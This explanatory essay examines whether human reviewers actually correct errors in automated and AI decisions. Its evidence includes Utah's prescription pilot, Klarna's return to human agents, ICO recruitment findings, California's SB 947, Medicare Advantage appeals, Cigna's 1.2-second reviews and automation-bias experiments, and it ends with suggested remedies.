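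A review stage that ends after a set total of cases can miss poor performance on one type of case. Doctronic, another company in the programme, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026. Doctronic could originally seek to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten groups, all of them could advance only after 2,500 reviews, but each would be properly tested. Legion Health, a third company, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage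 and nine in the second.

Utah also tries to prevent companies from saving money on reviewers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", and patients can ask for a human at any time without giving a reason. Independence is harder to secure, as Fadul both advises Nolla and is on the team of doctors overseeing its pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Other doctors may approve the individual prescriptions, but an overseer with a stake in the product has a conflict of interest that outside auditors need to watch. The state says independent firms and academic organisations will check the decision logs.

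### Klarna's return to human agents

Companies can also cut support staff too far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Its workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year without layoffs, because the company had not replaced people who left, Finextra reports. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reduce it to 2,000.

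In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting customer service agents again so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which agents log in remotely when they want to work, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that these agents would eventually replace the few thousand whom Klarna used through outside contractors.

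At last report, Klarna was increasing automation while keeping a flexible group of people for the conversations that need them, despite headlines that it had abandoned AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, reports that by early 2026 Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700.

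Klarna's figures show why that flexibility is useful. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two thirds of the total, which left about 1.15 million for people. If the assistant's share had been five percentage points lower, people would have had about 170,000 more conversations that month, an increase of 15%. Freelancers who log in on demand can handle that kind of increase in simple refund questions. They are less suited to a disputed account closure or an allegation of bias, where the reviewer has to know the rules and follow the case for weeks.

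## Does human review correct the errors it receives?

Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO interprets this to mean that a reviewer must be able to change the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to do so. Applying the system's answer without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Helping to design a recruitment system doesn't count either, because that work is finished before anyone applies for a job.

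The definition is already law, but the ICO's guidance on this test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was still a draft in June. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and organisations should check for a final version before relying on its details. The ICO will withdraw its older guidance when it finishes the new text, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

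A reviewer can meet this standard and still miss most errors, because it covers what reviewers can do and whether they consider the case, not how often they are right.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. The evidence indicated that in practice employers were using the tools alone to make decisions.

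The problem was mainly with low scores, as in the ICO's example of the manager who rejected a candidate with a click. In a similar case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

Workload makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a manager has ten hours for 1,000 applications. Spending five minutes on each of 100 green candidates uses more than eight hours, which leaves under seven seconds for each of the other 900.

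The employers took part voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so practice elsewhere may be worse. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

Employers now have two lawful options. They can give every candidate a meaningful review, or they can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, including human intervention on request. The ICO has also written to 16 organisations, according to its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The European Data Protection Board plans its own action on recruitment in 2027.

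### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a law on automated discipline and dismissal, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Both dates appear in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) and in the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer could presumably still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

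The duty is weaker than some descriptions of the bill suggested. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, referred to "independent verification", but the final text doesn't use that phrase. The reviewer may use other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or witness interviews, but may also use the data behind the original output.

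Suppose a warehouse system reports that an employee did nothing for two hours, when her scanner was actually broken. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will see two empty hours and confirm the mistake, while one who asks her supervisor will learn that the scanner was broken. The text appears to allow either method, so a careful employer should require at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the system.

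The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and the notice must name someone to contact. On request, the employee can get a description of her own data that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of that data. The earlier version also covered account deactivations, but the final duties mention only discipline and dismissal of employees, so they probably don't protect contractors such as Uber drivers.

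The labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the No Robo Bosses Act, and employees cannot sue under it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, 2026). Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the output. This gives employers a good reason to keep records of reviews.

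The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time and costs $100, then counting only this penalty, an employer saves money by skipping reviews if the authorities catch fewer than one violation in five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could make skipping reviews much more expensive.

### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

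Appeals are one test of whether reviewers change wrong decisions. Medicare Advantage is private insurance for Americans who qualify for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and patients or doctors can appeal a refusal.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers all these insurers. They received 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 changed decisions.

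In the latest data, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish how many denials people appealed. The fall from 81% to 67% doesn't show that appeals have become less successful, because the 2025 figures cover only six large insurers, exclude urgent appeals and use different weights.

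When an insurer overturns a denial, the first reviewer may still have judged the file correctly, because some requests lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The delay is the same for the patient, but preventing it takes a better request form if a document was missing, and better reviewers or software if one was misread.

The 80.7% reversal rate also can't be applied to the other 3.6 million denials because, as with Anthropic's account bans, the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest. The known reversals amount to 9.3% of all denials. By this measure, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every denial without an appeal was right, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the denials without appeals could narrow this range.

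The selection of cases does not work in a simple way either. If rarer appeals were always stronger, Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, should have had a high overturn rate. It had the lowest, at 51%. (Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.)

The prospect of outside review may help explain why appeals succeed so often. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A federal inspector has suggested that insurers look more closely at appeals when they know someone else will check the result. In two other US programmes, Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, upheld denials get no automatic outside medical review, and insurers overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials respectively in 2025. The programmes cover different patients, so comparing them does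 not prove that outside review makes insurers look more closely.

All these figures include denials that people made without AI, so they are evidence about how well appeals work, not about how often software is wrong.

### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described PxDx, a system at the US insurer Cigna. It compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna covered for that diagnosis. If the claim was for a test or procedure not on the list, the system sent it to a doctor, who could reject claims in batches.

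According to internal records the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna disputed the article's account. It said PxDx was not AI, helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill.

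Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had not reviewed their insurance claims as their plans and state law required. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

The average of 1.2 seconds comes from the company's own records, and nobody can read a medical file in that time. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a quick denial could have been correct if the policy excluded that test for the patient's diagnosis. But the doctors' signatures gave no extra assurance, because they would have looked the same on a wrong denial.

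### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested it with 2,784 people in the US who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

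The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Average accuracy was between 66% and 68%. A participant who rejected every figure without reading the tables would have scored 57%, so checking added only about ten percentage points.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

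Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. The sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it, but the task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help much.

The interface required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants corrected fewer wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites the experiment as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct AI, but the extra effort did not make participants less accurate overall.

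The time participants took had almost no correlation with accuracy in a simple comparison. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors, the researchers found that slower participants missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign participants to work quickly or slowly, so more careful people may have taken longer.

A 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues imposed time pressure on 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

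In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors than people who distrusted it, even though every table had an objectively right answer. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong had no clear effect on later answers. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers will become more alert after noticing a few mistakes.

### Do experts do better?

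Crowd workers checking emissions tables have less at stake than a doctor or recruiter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had experts do tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks.

Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people completed an identification task, then saw advice and could change their answers. Members of the US public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. But the cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice that contradicted their answers.

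An AI's errors can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Experts in experiments know that someone is watching and rarely have hundreds of cases waiting, so they may behave differently at the end of a long shift at work.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also change correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring whether people catch AI errors together with whether they leave correct output alone. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that reviewers correct and f the share of right outputs that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

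e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong.

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Catch 80% of errors and spoil 0.5% of right outputs | 240 | 49 | 109 |
| Catch 50% of errors and spoil 2% of right outputs | 150 | 194 | 344 |

The last group of reviewers catches half the errors but still leaves more than there were at the start, because most of the outputs are right and even a low rate of mistaken changes adds many new errors. Review is more likely to help in a queue where many outputs are wrong, which is one reason to choose escalation triggers carefully.

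The value of the review also depends on how serious the errors were. If all 150 corrections prevented wrongful dismissals and all 194 spoiled outputs were clumsy sentences, the review would have been worthwhile.

### Which remedies work?

The best direct evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs on 199 people. People using these designs followed wrong AI advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked these designs least. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also lists deciding first among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

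The main disadvantage of this kind of review is cost, since the reviewer has to do the whole task. Organisations could reserve it for serious decisions and a random sample of others. It also leaves reviewers' own biases in place, such as those in the European hiring experiment.

Giving reviewers an AI explanation takes less effort but is less reliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations can still help when they make an answer easy to check, for example by linking to a register entry.

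Some indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer automation errors in a flight simulation when they expected to account for their overall performance or accuracy. The effect came from expecting to be questioned, so written reasons may achieve little if nobody reads them.

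Many organisations ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI, which makes agreement the easier choice. The emissions experiment suggests this will reduce both good and bad overrides. A fairer rule is to require a short reason either way, including one fact the reviewer checked outside the AI's output, because without that fact reviewers may just paste in the AI's explanation.

Planting errors in the cases sent for review is the most direct way to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. It may also improve their performance, because people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to find objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. That was a visual task, and there is less evidence on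 planted errors in reviews of complaints or job applications.

If an organisation plants 50 wrong outputs and reviewers catch 35, it can estimate a catch rate of 70%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. It also needs to include outputs known to be correct, to measure how many the reviewers change to something wrong. The planted errors should include kinds that are hard to spot, because a test made up only of swapped digits would make the reviewers look much better than they are. Software must remove every planted case before anyone acts on it.

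A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose errors in the emissions task were an equal mix of swapped digits, wrong years, wrong categories and misunderstood rules. At the catch rates above, one reviewer would miss 33% of them. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, 11% of the errors would get past both. But both would struggle with the same rules, so about 15% would get past both, and more than three quarters of those would come from misunderstood rules.

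Even that estimate assumes that the reviewers work separately. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two people working together were as likely as one to miss problems the automation had missed or to follow its wrong instructions. A second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's answer, and ideally should have different expertise. Medicare appeals meet part of this condition because someone who was not involved in the first decision must decide them.

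Override records are easy to keep and can reveal superficial review. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated.

A high agreement rate does not by itself prove that human review is failing. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with 98% of them and has a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in a batch of 100. Finding nothing to override in 1,000 cases would be very suspicious. Agreement records are more informative when combined with review times and results on planted errors. They can also show whether reviewers put less effort into certain cases, as Alibaba's workers seemed to do when they took over chats from angry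 customers.

If an organisation can use only two of these measures, planted errors and independent decisions on a small sample are probably the best choice, because they measure mistakes, while written reasons and override records mostly measure whether reviewers followed the procedure.

### When should an organisation remove the system?

Sometimes no practical form of review will correct the errors. Reviewers may have no evidence beyond what the system used, or may need as long to check an output as they would to produce it themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect. Oversight could then make a faulty system seem safe and shift the blame to the reviewer. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, public agencies should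 have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

The strongest objection is that people also make mistakes without AI. If an organisation replaces a system that errs in 3% of cases with employees who err in 6%, it doubles its errors. Organisations should compare the system alone, the system with reviewers and people alone on the same cases, and look at who the errors harm as well as how many there are.

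Removing the system from one kind of decision may be enough. Medicare Advantage insurers could let software approve requests and have a doctor make every denial after reading the patient's file. At ten minutes each, the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would take about 683,000 hours, or roughly 520 full-time doctors each spending six hours a day on cases. This would be expensive, but the plans cover 33 million people, and careful first reviews would avoid some of the 470,000 appeals.

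The nurse's case needs a similar division. A reviewer can check her licence against the register in minutes, so software can keep drafting that part of her profile. There is no register of correct scores, but the hiring platform could ask several recruiters to do the blind rating suggested for her bias complaint separately. If their ratings differ widely, a single reviewer has no reliable way to tell whether her score of 41 is wrong. The platform should then stop ranking nurses by the score and let hospitals search by licence, experience and availability.
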